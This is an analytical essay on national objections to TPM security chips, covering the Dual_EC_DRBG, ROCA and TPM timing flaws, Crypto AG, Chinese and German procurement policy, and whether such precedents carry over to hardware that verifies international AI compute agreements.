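Testing a random number generator's output can't rule out deliberate weakening, because the output of a weakened generator can look perfectly random to everyone who doesn't know the secret. Inspecting the generator itself is also difficult. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of problems in Common Criteria evaluations, draws partly on Patel's own work at an American testing laboratory. It reports that the physical source of randomness is often in a component licensed from another company. The product's vendor can't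 document it, and the supplier refuses to. Many products also have no supported way to release the raw data that a laboratory needs.

At least one state has deliberately weakened a random number generator. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator based on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. The next year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number linking them. Anyone who knew that number could predict all of the generator's later output after seeing about 32 bytes, and nobody else could tell whether anyone knew it.

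On 5 September 2013, about two weeks after Zeit Online's article on Windows 8, The New York Times reported that NSA documents appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered this weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA ten million dollars to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

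The NSA lost control of the weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced one of the points in its version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own. Whoever did it could probably read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair weakens the industry's argument that a public specification is a safe one. Dual_EC_DRBG was public too, and researchers spotted the danger within about a year, but products kept using it for years. The affair is not evidence against the chip, because TPM 2.0 does not require Dual_EC_DRBG. Officials who worried in August 2013 that the NSA might interfere with a security standard had good reason to, though they could not have proved it at the time.

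### The Infineon flaw of 2017

The most serious known failure of TPM keys involved a German manufacturer, Infineon, and there is no sign that any agency was behind it. On 16 October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues announced in *ROCA* (2017) that many Infineon chips generated weak RSA keys. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and Infineon's software chose them from far too small a set, so someone who knew only the public half of a key could calculate the secret half.

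A government or a criminal group could afford the calculation. For a 2,048-bit key, the most common length, it would take one processor core about 140 years at worst and half that on average, but the work divides easily among many computers. The researchers estimated the cost at 20,000 to 40,000 dollars per key.

They had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys by then. In the full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, they estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. It turned up in:

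- 10 of the 41 laptop models with TPMs that they examined. Every Infineon TPM in a laptop introduced since 2013 had the flaw, whether it followed version 1.2 or 2.0.
- 71,417 of the keys on Estonian identity cards, in a random sample of 130,152 citizens.
- All 4,414 keys in a sample from Estonia's e-residents, foreigners to whom the country issues a digital identity.

A weak storage key in a TPM could expose every key stored under it. Nemec and colleagues concluded that someone who stole a laptop could in some configurations get around BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, but they did not test this. A weak attestation key would let an attacker forge reports and start altered software unnoticed.

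Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so the company had used a shortcut called "Fast Prime" since about 2010. Infineon said the endorsement key was safe because it was generated during production by a slower method. If so, the factory's role in making that key, which the critics of 2013 distrusted, happened to protect it.

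The researchers who found the flaw say it came from the way Infineon's software built primes and did not depend on a faulty random number generator. The blog post anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) blamed shortcuts in the generator. For the owner, the result was much the same as with a weakened generator, since far fewer keys were possible than their length suggested. An owner with one chip had practically no chance of noticing this. The researchers noticed because they had collected a large number of keys and found a statistical pattern in them. They then published a free test that could check any single key within microseconds.

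The flaw also shows how hard it would be to prove sabotage. Infineon's explanation that the shortcut was meant to increase speed is convincing, because such shortcuts are common on small chips and the researchers thought the same. But an agency that wanted to weaken RSA keys could have ordered a very similar shortcut and given the same explanation.

### The timing flaws of 2019

Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found that the time some TPMs took to sign a message varied slightly with a secret number used in the signature. By timing many signatures, they could work out the signing key. Recovering the key from Intel's firmware TPM took about 1,300 signatures and a few minutes. For a discrete chip from the European maker STMicroelectronics, it took just under 40,000 signatures and about 80 minutes.

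Working over a local network, they also recovered a key in about five hours from a server that used Intel's TPM to prove its identity to people logging in. An attacker with the key could pose as the server. They found no usable leak in the Infineon chip they tested.

Moghimi and colleagues wrote that TPMs were in "hundreds of thousands" of computers, which seems low given how many PCs contain Intel chips. They reported the flaw to Intel on 1 February 2019. Intel said it had used an outdated version of its own cryptographic software, and released a fix on 12 November. STMicroelectronics supplied an improved chip, and the team confirmed in September that it could withstand the attack.

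The comparison somewhat supports Germany's preference for discrete chips, because Intel's firmware TPM was much easier to break. But the discrete chip also failed, even though it had the kind of certificate the German white paper required.

### What the certificates had covered

The BSI had certified Infineon's key-generation software, and according to Infineon nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon's TPM was certified at level 4 of the Common Criteria, and other products with the same flaw were certified at level 5. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the software without its source code, even for certification. The STMicroelectronics chip is a more embarrassing case, because it had an EAL4+ certificate under requirements that expressly included protection against timing attacks.

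Moghimi and colleagues called this the second time that Common Criteria evaluation had failed to provide the expected security. At least one earlier failure did not involve TPMs. In 2013 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues calculated at least 184 secret keys from Taiwanese citizens' smart cards, some of which had faulty random number generators. The BSI had certified the cards' chip to EAL4+ after tests by a German laboratory, according to their web page, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*.

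Part of the explanation is that a laboratory checks only the vendor's own claims. Patel adds that the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. Ansper (2017), in slides for an Estonian audience, also says that being certified is not the same as being secure.

Certification may still have some value. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of Common Criteria certificates and known vulnerabilities, found no correlation between a product's evaluation level and its number of vulnerabilities. Higher levels did go with less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). It was therefore reasonable to expect Germany's EAL4+ rule to keep out some of the worst products, but the rule was poor protection against a subtle error and would have been worse against a deliberate one.

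The 2017 flaw also weakens the case for simply preferring domestic suppliers. A German company made the chips and a German authority certified its products, yet the flaw went unnoticed for years. A state that supervises a manufacturer may be able to prevent deliberate sabotage but still miss the manufacturer's mistakes.

### Hidden functions and Crypto AG

TCG reserves a range of command numbers for functions that chip makers add themselves, so a TPM may legitimately do more than the specification describes. A maker could also leave a command out of its documentation. Software on the computer, or a person with access to the hardware, would still have to send that command. With a discrete TPM, an owner can record what passes between the chip and the processor and look for commands that should not be there. This is laborious, and encrypted commands would limit what the owner could learn. A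 firmware TPM has no exposed connection to record.

Some PC hardware has undocumented functions. In 2017 the security company Positive Technologies found a hidden setting that turns off most of Intel's Management Engine. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for computer makers whose customers were evaluating an American government programme for high-security computers. This hidden function gave the people who used it more control over their machines, but most owners did not know it was available.

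Crypto AG is the clearest case of a state turning a security supplier against its customers. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, from internal histories of the operation, that the CIA and the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the company sell weakened machines so that they could read its customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

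According to the Washington Post, the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its links with the West. This is probably the best evidence for China's argument that it should use domestic chips. The machines came from a neutral country and worked as customers expected. Full control over every switch, as Germany wanted for TPMs, would not have revealed the weakness to customers. The affair also gives other countries a reason to be wary of German assurances, since the BSI grew out of the BND's cipher office.

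A TPM would be riskier to subvert than the specialised machines Crypto AG sold to governments, because anyone can buy a laptop and study its TPM, as researchers did in 2017 and 2019. A weakness in every chip would also expose American companies and government departments. An agency could avoid exposing them by altering only the chips meant for a particular customer, which independent researchers would be unlikely to see.

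None of this shows that the NSA had a back door in TPM 2.0, and nobody offered public evidence of one in 2013. The American government had openly fought strong encryption in the 1990s, so Tom's Guide thought the NSA's silence about trusted computing might point to an agreement with the companies. But the NSA's duty to protect American government systems explains the silence just as well.

No public evidence of such a back door seems to have appeared since. The closest evidence in Snowden's documents concerns older chips. In 2015 The Intercept published a summary of a 2010 talk at a CIA-sponsored conference, in which researchers described extracting keys from five manufacturers' TPMs by measuring the chips' power use. This shows that people working with American intelligence wanted to get into TPMs. It also weakly suggests that they had no easier way to do so. The lack of evidence is only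 moderately reassuring, because Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades.

### Stopping the machine

A TPM could make a computer stop working even if no secret agency or dishonest manufacturer were involved. If the chip fails or someone clears it, the owner needs a recovery key stored elsewhere to read a disk whose key was sealed in the chip. Firmware can clear the chip deliberately or by mistake.

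If an authority revokes a chip's certificate, the computer will still start, but servers that require a valid attestation will refuse its connection. For an office worker whose files are all on such servers, this is little different in practice from a computer that won't start.

Estonia learned in 2017 how disruptive this can be, though with identity cards rather than TPMs. The researchers had told Infineon about the weak keys in early February. In June an Austrian company warned all EU members, but according to *sec-certs* the warning named a firm that built products with the chip, not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards had the flaw until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use them to vote online. On 3 November it blocked the cards and began to issue new certificates, according to anarc.at. Officials had found no sign that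 anyone had misused the flaw.

Estonia made this decision itself, about its own cards. If a ministry's TPMs had depended on a foreign certificate authority, that authority might have made the same decision for the ministry, perhaps without notice.

Infineon could correct its TPMs with a firmware update, whereas the faulty software on many smart cards was in memory that nobody could change. In 2017 the update saved many owners from having to replace their computers, but it relied on outsiders' power to alter a chip after its sale, which the German government distrusted. An owner who refused all outside updates would have kept the weak software. The white paper's condition, informed consent by the owner, would have allowed the repair if the owner could judge it or trusted someone who could.

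## What each state accepted later, and what that shows about its objection

China and Germany both kept buying computers with security chips after 2013, and what they accepted is evidence about what they had objected to. Five motives could explain the objections, and each predicts different behavior.

| Main motive | What the state should do later |
|---|---|
| Distrust of foreign makers | Keep foreign products out however well it can inspect them, and accept domestic ones that follow the international standard |
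| Distrust of foreign algorithms | Accept foreign chips that run its own algorithms, and refuse domestic chips that don't |
| Lack of inspection | Accept foreign products once its experts have examined them |
| Loss of owner control | Accept products from any country if the owner can manage them and switch them off, and refuse domestic ones that fail this test |
| Industrial policy | Exclude foreign products where domestic firms can replace them, even if the products matter little for security |

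A state can have several of these motives at once. Later events, such as Snowden's disclosures and American limits on exports to China, also influenced states' conduct, so what a government bought in 2024 is only indirect evidence of what worried it in 2006.

### Security chips in Chinese servers

Lenovo's server manual *Enable TPM/TCM* says that the company does not support integrated TPMs (those built into the server) for customers in mainland China. These customers can instead install a small adapter card with either a TCM or a TPM from NationZ, a Chinese chip maker.

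The options differ between models. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* for another product says that customers in China can have only TCM. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* allows either kind of adapter and doesn't name a maker. Lenovo's *Enable TPM*, for a server that supports only version 2.0, mentions a TPM adapter but not TCM. That server is probably the newest of the four. If so, Lenovo no longer offers the national module on every model.

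Lenovo is a Chinese company, so the restriction evidently depends on the chip, regardless of who made the server. The adapter also makes commercial sense, because it lets Lenovo build the same board for every country and add a chip that China accepts.

Dell, an American company, sells a "China-specific" TPM that also comes from NationZ. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last changed in August 2025, describes a problem with one model of this chip. ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server, would not turn on its TPM encryption because the chip had no certificate for its endorsement key, which ESXi requires before it trusts an individual server. Dell suggested using its ordinary TPM "if allowed by Chinese law", leaving customers to find out whether the law allowed it. Two later NationZ parts work with ESXi's encryption, though not in every server.

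All this fits distrust of foreign makers better than distrust of foreign algorithms. VMware wrote ESXi for the international algorithms, so the NationZ chips that work with it presumably run those in addition to any Chinese ones. OSCCA had already accepted international algorithms on domestic chips by 2007, when it licensed chips that followed TPM 1.2. China's vote for TPM 2.0 in 2015 is also easier to understand if Chinese firms were going to make the chips China used.

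### Windows 11 on Chinese PCs

The evidence from ordinary PCs is less clear. Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 and required a TPM 2.0. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* reported that many Chinese users could not install it. One user wrote on the social network Weibo that Dell had left the TPM out of laptops it sold in China to comply with Chinese policy. Ye dated China's ban on foreign TPMs to 1999, but OSCCA did not apply the 1999 encryption rules to TPMs until 2006.

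The complaints are weak evidence that a ban is still in force. Verdict reported a survey of 30 million Windows devices in which nearly half had no TPM enabled, so a user in any country might have seen the same error message.

There are also signs that TPM 2.0 was already lawful in Chinese PCs. According to TechRepublic's *Windows 11* (2021), Microsoft had required the chip in new Windows PCs since July 2016, but in China only since 2018. Microsoft is unlikely to have set that date if it expected the authorities to forbid the chip. Tkachenko added a note to *Users in China may encounter Windows 11 upgrade issues* that some readers in China said only version 1.2 was banned. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but it fits the 2018 date. If those readers are right, many Chinese consumers were probably using American firmware TPMs, which come with Intel and AMD processors, and China's distrust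 of foreign makers did not extend to every home computer.

Microsoft could also approve the sale of Windows 11 machines without an enabled TPM if they were special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders or systems with a customer's own version of the software. Tom's Hardware guessed in *Windows 11 to Ship Without TPM Requirement for 'Special Purpose' Systems* that the exception was meant for countries such as China and Russia. William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the South China Morning Post that Microsoft already had such versions for both countries. According to Tkachenko, only large corporate customers could get them. A German ministry that wanted the chip turned off could presumably have asked for the same exception.

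### Looser rules on paper

China's written rules became more open to foreign products after 2020. The Cryptography Law took effect in January 2020, and lists of controlled products followed a year later. According to KPMG's *New Year Brings New Chinese Trade Controls on Cryptography* (2021), importers need a licence for encrypted telephones and fax machines, and for certain devices whose main function is encryption or that encrypt traffic between networks.

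Security chips are only on the export list. A general-purpose chip needs an export licence only if it encrypts more than 10 gigabits per second or produces more than 50,000 signatures per second. The STMicroelectronics TPM that researchers attacked in 2019 produced about eight signatures per second. Chips made for specific fields, such as electric power, taxation, public security and finance, need an export licence at lower speeds too.

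China left foreign TPMs off the import list, which suggests it no longer wanted to stop them at the border. The law also requires officials to treat companies with foreign investment equally, whereas OSCCA had certified only Chinese-owned firms. The State Council's 2023 revision of the commercial cryptography regulation continued in this direction. Products that affect national security or the public interest must pass tests before sale, but certification is voluntary for most others.

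These rules do not settle what a bank or ministry will buy. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how a standard that is officially only recommended can become compulsory in practice. A government office may write it into a tender, or a private customer may refuse to buy without the matching certificate. This may be why Dell was still unsure about its ordinary TPM in 2025, although the import list would not have kept it out.

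CSIS also described a dispute about the TPM itself within TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 began to admit foreign companies in 2016. One of its working groups, which included foreign members, voted to stop an initiative on compatibility with the TPM. TC260 then gave the matter to its encryption group, which foreigners could not join. Chinese versions of the TPM standard had required Chinese algorithms for some tasks. The committee may have wanted to protect that requirement, or equally the firms that made the chips.

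### The 2024 office-equipment standard

In one recent case China dropped a requirement for its own module. On 29 September 2024 it published a recommended security standard for printers, scanners, copiers and fax machines. According to SESEC, the first draft would have done three things that worried foreign manufacturers:

- It would have shut foreign suppliers out of government purchases.
- It would have required that political or diplomatic events could not interrupt the supply of other firms' technology.
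- It would have made the TCM compulsory.

The committee had removed the first two by the time it published a draft for comment in 2023. Foreign suppliers then objected to the third, which would have required them to replace the TPM with a TCM in their medium and high-level devices. They said this would cost too much. The final text makes the TCM optional.

The decision to make the TCM optional suggests that the requirement was negotiable, at least for office machines such as printers and copiers. These machines handle confidential documents, so if Chinese officials had thought a foreign security chip in one was a serious danger, a complaint about cost should not have changed their minds. But a ministry can still ask for a TCM in its own tenders, so foreign suppliers may have gained less than the text implies.

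The rule about interrupted supply suggests a worry that none of the five motives fully covers. Even if an American supplier's products are trustworthy, it cannot promise that its government will never forbid it to deliver them. The BSI raised a related worry in 2013 when it warned that outsiders could stop German computers from working.

### Windows 10 for the Chinese government

China also accepted an American operating system for some government offices, on conditions that German officials would have recognised. BetaNews' *Windows 10 China Government Edition allows China to control encryption and telemetry* reported that China had banned Windows from government computers in 2014. The ban was on new purchases of Windows 8, which had worried German officials the year before.

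Microsoft then spent two years cooperating with a Chinese security review of Windows 10. According to Fortune (2017), it also said it would open a centre in Beijing where officials could examine its products for security flaws. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 China Government Edition and the new Surface Pro* (2017) presented the resulting government edition, which came from a joint venture with CETC, a state-owned electronics group. The first customers to try it were the customs service, the city of Shanghai and Westone, a state-owned security company.

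Unlike the ordinary business version, the government edition left out OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. It also let government offices use their own encryption algorithms and control updates and telemetry (the data Windows sends back about how people use it). *Microsoft unveils Windows tailored for government customers* (He, 2017) reported that the aim was to keep all data in China.

China's acceptance is hard to explain by distrust of foreign makers alone, because most of the code was still American. It fits three of the other motives, since China could inspect the product, choose the algorithms and control the updates. China got all these concessions together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Chinese officials seem to have cared about control after the sale, as the Germans did, though only for the state's own machines.

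### Processors and security software

China's acceptance of Windows did not last. *China bans Intel and AMD chips from government kit* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report about a list of products that had passed a Chinese "safety and reliability" evaluation. The authorities published the list with little notice late in 2023, and every processor, operating system and database on it was made in China, which left out Intel, AMD and Windows. A local official told the newspaper that the standards were the first clear nationwide instructions for replacing foreign technology in government, the military and the state sector.

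If lack of inspection had been China's main objection, two years of review and a centre in Beijing should have helped Windows to stay. In hindsight, the 2017 conditions look like a temporary arrangement for a product that China could not yet replace.

The same is true of processors. In 2007 Chinese planners made an exception for them, though the security case for replacing them was just as strong then. By 2023 Chinese processors were good enough for office work, although the 2024 article estimated they were still a few generations behind the best American ones.

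China extended the exclusions to private companies in January 2026. The authorities told domestic firms to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli companies, according to three people cited by Reuters (*Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software*, The Straits Times). Officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Elbalad.news, citing Bloomberg, reported that the authorities told firms to switch to domestic products by the first half of 2026 and accused the suppliers of links to intelligence agencies, without offering evidence.

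The fear is reasonable in general, though security software has far more access than a TPM does. Analysts cited in The Business Times' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* noted that security companies often employ former intelligence officers and that their software has sweeping access to customers' networks.

Two features of the January list suggest that China was not only protecting its own companies. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty told Reuters that they did not sell in China, so banning them won no customers for Chinese rivals. Almost all the companies named were also American or Israeli, but a government trying to reserve the market for domestic firms would have had as much reason to exclude Japanese and European ones. The list fits distrust of particular foreign states better than distrust of foreigners in general.

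The software ban is also consistent with retaliation. CSIS predicted in 2018 that China would use its cybersecurity reviews against American companies in a trade war. Two of the banned firms, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, had recently published reports blaming hacking on groups linked to China. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) reported the ban alongside a halt to imports of an American AI chip and linked both to a push for self-sufficiency.

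The ban may have been less complete than the first reports suggested. Reuters could not find out how many companies received the order. In August 2026 China opened a formal security review of the products Palo Alto Networks sells there, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). A review would have had little purpose if every Chinese customer had already stopped using the products. CSIS described this kind of review as a "black box", because the authorities do not publish criteria and can start a review long after a product has entered the market.

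### Windows in German offices

German offices went on using Windows, but there is little public evidence about how they set up the TPM. At the end of 2025, the interior ministry and the authorities under it had 74,349 workplaces with Microsoft licences, according to the federal government's answer to questions from Die Linke, an opposition party (Deutscher Bundestag, *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen*, 2026). At 10,821 of these workplaces, staff also had alternative software such as Linux or LibreOffice.

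A Microsoft licence may cover Windows, office programs or both, and the figures are not broken down by Windows version. But free support for the ordinary editions of Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. An office that stayed with Windows then had to pay for further updates, use a special long-term edition or move to Windows 11, which normally requires a TPM 2.0. Many federal computers therefore very likely now run Windows with the chip that the economics ministry had found unacceptable "in this form".

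The state of Berlin has been more open about its choice. A report to the state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, explained that devices had to move to Windows 11 to keep meeting security rules, and that the standard "BerlinPC" now comes only with that system. The 2012 white paper set federal policy, so Berlin was not going back on a commitment of its own. Its officials had evidently come to see unsupported software as the greater risk.

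The BSI gave similar advice after support for Windows 10 ended, recommending that users upgrade or change to another operating system, according to guidance from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. For most PC users an upgrade means Windows 11, so the agency treats a system that relies on TPM 2.0 as one acceptable choice. This is consistent with its 2013 statement, but the advice is for users in general and does not show whether the BSI still thinks the federal administration loses control.

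If loss of owner control was the main German objection, we would expect federal offices to have insisted on managing the chip themselves. No public document seems to show an office demanding sole control as a condition of buying Windows. Offices may have done so privately, but the BSI's study of Windows 10 suggests that they would have lost some of the chip's functions. The Chancellery and the intelligence services, where the white paper's strict rule would matter most, refused to describe their software because the details could help attackers.

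Germany most likely meant the objection but did not enforce it. The white paper contained no penalties, and by 2014 Germany had failed to get the specification changed. Its offices depended on Windows programs, so refusing Windows would have been expensive and disruptive. Their continued use of Windows therefore shows that they cared less about controlling the chip than about keeping their software, though officials could still have disliked the terms.

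### Does foreign origin explain Germany's objection?

The German complaints of October 2014 were about who could switch off and manage the TPM, and they applied to chips from Infineon, a German company, as much as to anyone else's. Distrust of foreign chip makers therefore explains very little of what Germany did in the dispute. A ministry worried about where its chips came from could have bought them from Infineon and stopped objecting.

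Industrial policy does not explain the objection well either. Infineon stood to gain a much larger market from Microsoft's plan to require a TPM in every certified PC, yet the German government was criticising the standard that Infineon's chips would follow. The demand for separate, certified chips did favour Infineon over Intel's firmware TPMs, but it also had a security reason.

The white paper's rule applied to German firms too, but the dispute would probably have attracted less attention in August 2013 if Microsoft had been German.

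Dependence on American companies has since become a much larger part of the German debate. In the preamble to its questions, Die Linke argued that Microsoft could paralyse the administration by withholding products and updates. The party pointed out that Microsoft had blocked the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in May 2025 after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft later said it would not block customers' accounts in future, but Die Linke thought the company might go back on this.

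The government has responded by keeping more of the system under its own control. Henrich reported in *Microsoft-Störung* that parliament's email kept working during an outage of Microsoft's Outlook service. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister for digital affairs, said that the federal administration runs such services on its own servers. He also advised against depending on one supplier and mentioned that strong German companies offer cloud and email services. Running its own servers protects an office from an outage at Microsoft, but not from a Microsoft update that stops its computers from starting.

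Germany is replacing foreign software slowly. Only 8,756 licences for openDesk, an office package developed on the federal government's behalf, were in use in April 2026. But the state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved almost 80 per cent of its office workplaces to open-source software by the end of 2025. Germany now talks about foreign suppliers in terms closer to those China used in 2007, but it has done much less to exclude them.

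### Telling security from industrial policy

In most of the Chinese cases, security and industrial motives would lead to the same action. Buying a NationZ adapter reduces reliance on American chip makers and supports a Chinese company. The processor list and the switch to domestic security software do the same on a larger scale.

The order in which China replaced foreign products does not show whether its motive was security or helping domestic industry. China excluded foreign TPMs early, when three domestic firms could supply alternatives, and foreign processors much later. A government that wanted to help its industry would follow this order, but one that cared only about security would also wait until it had something to buy instead.

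Chinese offices' acceptance of slower processors under the new rules is not reliable evidence that security comes first either, because governments often accept worse products for some years in the hope that guaranteed sales will help domestic firms catch up. The 2024 concession on printers is slightly better evidence that officials did not consider the TCM essential to security, though they may simply have thought printers less important than computers.

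CSIS argued that Chinese policy wrongly assumes that geography matters for security. This goes too far, since Crypto AG's customers would have been safer with machines they had built competently themselves. CSIS's criticism of the scoring system for "secure and controllable" products is stronger. The system gave credit if economic and political factors did not influence the supplier's core staff and products, but a Chinese company under pressure from its own government could still score well.

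The two motives also partly overlap. A country that fears losing access to foreign chips needs domestic factories for security, and those factories need customers. Industrial policy is then one way the country pursues security, and its officials might not be able to say which motive came first.

A better test would be a case in which a foreign-owned firm made TPMs in China with Chinese algorithms, under full inspection, and asked to sell them to ministries. If China refused, foreign algorithms, lack of inspection and loss of state supervision would be poor explanations. The remaining explanations would be fear of the foreign parent company or protection of domestic firms. No such case appears to be on the public record. The 2020 law's promise of equal treatment would make a refusal harder to justify, but the law still lets a ministry choose another supplier.

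## Whether the precedent carries over to hardware that verifies AI agreements

A Chinese ministry that distrusts foreign TPMs can buy Chinese ones instead. Two rival states that wanted to check each other's AI development would have a harder problem, because both would have to trust reports from the same equipment.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of what that equipment might be. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and draws on 18 interviews with experts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that engineers still have to build much of the technology and test it under attack.

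### One check, step by step

A verification enclave is a sealed computing environment that checks a host's secret AI workloads and releases only agreed results. The host state is where the AI hardware is located, and the verifying state relies on the results.

Suppose two states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model. The host state has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each of which manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the data centre could perform:

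10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times the limit, so the verifying state has good reason to ask what the chips were doing. The host says that it spent 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations on training one model and 2.0 × 10²⁵ on answering users' questions. It will not show anyone the model, which is a commercial and perhaps a military secret. A check built from the methods that Baker and colleagues describe might run as follows:

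1. The host gives the enclave its training code, its data and copies of the model that it saved at different stages of training.
2. The enclave picks random stretches of the training and runs them again. If it starts from one saved copy and does not arrive at roughly the next one, the host's account is false.
3. The enclave looks at where each declared job began, in case the host split one forbidden job into two permitted ones.
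4. The enclave adds up the operations in all the declared jobs and compares the total with what the data centre could have done, using meters that record the chips' power consumption.
5. The enclave tells both states "compliant" or "not compliant", and nothing else.

In this example, the declared jobs leave 0.3 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained. Those are too few for a forbidden job on their own, but if the host had secretly added them to the declared training run, its total would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the limit. The enclave therefore could not confirm compliance, even if the host had complied and the gap came only from imprecise meters. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the agreed limit. The host would then have to plan smaller training runs than the treaty seems to allow.

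Some rules would need more judgement than this one. Human inspectors examining a model would learn things the host wanted to keep secret. Baker and colleagues cite a suggestion by Harack and colleagues (2025) that volunteers could do the work in physical isolation. For a rougher check, Baker and colleagues cite Heim and colleagues (2024) on using measurements such as power use to tell whether a data centre is training models or running finished ones.

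An enclave can check only the data centres that the verifying state knows about. Finding hidden ones takes inspectors, intelligence agencies and records that track chips from the factory onwards. An enclave's report is also only as reliable as its root of trust, so a report of compliance can't be trusted if someone has tampered with the enclave's processor or copied its signing key.

### Why a substitute chip convinces only one side

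This is the main reason to think that the TPM disputes were easier to settle than a dispute about verification would be:

1. A TPM serves the owner of the computer.
2. An owner who distrusts a foreign TPM can therefore replace it with a domestic one and lose little.
3. A verification enclave has to convince the verifying state as well as the host.
4. The verifying state has as much reason to distrust the host's chips as the host has to distrust the verifying state's.
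5. So neither state can solve the problem by supplying its own chip.

A TPM only partly serves its owner, because attestation exists to convince somebody else, such as an employer or a bank. China could replace the TPM with the TCM because, in the cases it cared about most, the Chinese state owned the laptop and also ran the server that checked it. An American bank could still refuse a TCM's report. Convincing both sides was therefore difficult from the start, but this hardly mattered while few Chinese computers needed foreigners to accept their attestations.

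It is harder to dispute that an enclave must convince both states if it is their only evidence, but they could have other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, and three of them (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying) do not require anyone to trust a chip. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff or other outside collaborators, and a government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. A verifying state with good sources could accept hardware it did not fully trust, because a cheating state would have to both fool the hardware and silence the staff. Human sources may become less useful, since AI systems are taking over more of the research and fewer people will be involved.

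The two states have similarly strong reasons to distrust each other, but they fear different things. The verifying state might want to steal the host's model or sabotage its data centre, while the host might want to hide a violation. The host has more chances to tamper with the equipment because it is on the host's territory. The chip's designer has its best chance to compromise the chip before anyone else has seen it. If a Chinese data centre ran on American processors, China would worry mainly about the designer, and the United States mainly about tampering by the host. If the same data centre ran on Huawei's processors, the United States would worry about both. China would have the same two worries if it were checking an American data centre with American chips.

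Even if all of this were right, the conclusion would follow only if the same component had to satisfy both states, and it may not have to. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers for checking the host's declarations. The verifying state supplies, guards and operates the computers, and the host controls everything around them. The host doesn't have to trust the chips to keep its secrets, because it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much information comes out. If the limit were one word a month, for example, the chips could not leak a model that takes up trillions of bits.

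Even under this arrangement, the verifying state may have to run its checks on a chip that it has good reason to suspect. To repeat the host's training closely, the enclave may need the same kind of processor that the host used, and the host's own firms may have designed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host also convert its code to run on the verifying state's hardware so that the results can be compared, but a small difference between results from two kinds of chip could be innocent or a sign of cheating.

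### What each state needs

| | Host state | Verifying state |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | The enclave must not report a violation that never happened | The enclave must not miss or hide a real violation |
| No leakage | The model, code and data must stay secret | The host must not learn the tests in advance if that would help it pass them |
| No power to shut the machine down | Nobody abroad may be able to stop the data centre | The host must not be able to switch off the checks unnoticed |

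The Chinese and German objections to the TPM also appear in this table. A maker that kept a copy of the signing key could forge reports, a danger that Chinese rules on domestic manufacture addressed. The German economics ministry worried about confidentiality, and the BSI worried that outsiders could stop a machine from working.

Germany's demand for sole control is compatible with verification. The verifying state has to rely on something the host can't change, but the complete control Germany wanted did not include the ability to forge a TPM's reports. A host could control every switch and password in its data centre, and even have the right to turn the enclave off, as long as the verifying state could see that it was off and draw its own conclusions. Germany's position does, however, rule out giving a foreign state the ability to stop the host's computers.

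Researchers' proposals differ most over the power to shut down AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish hardware that only verifies from hardware that also enforces. If the hardware only verifies, a state that breaks the rules can keep using its chips, and the other states have to respond with sanctions or other pressure. Hardware that also enforces blocks forbidden jobs, and in some versions one or more parties can restrict a particular user's chips more or less as they choose.

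Enforcement appeals to a verifying state because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to impose sanctions. A host would face the sabotage risk that the BSI warned about, on a much larger scale. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which chips need regular licences, but the host issues them to itself while the verifying state watches. The verifying state would then know which chips were running but have no veto over the licences.

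### Whose chips would both sides accept?

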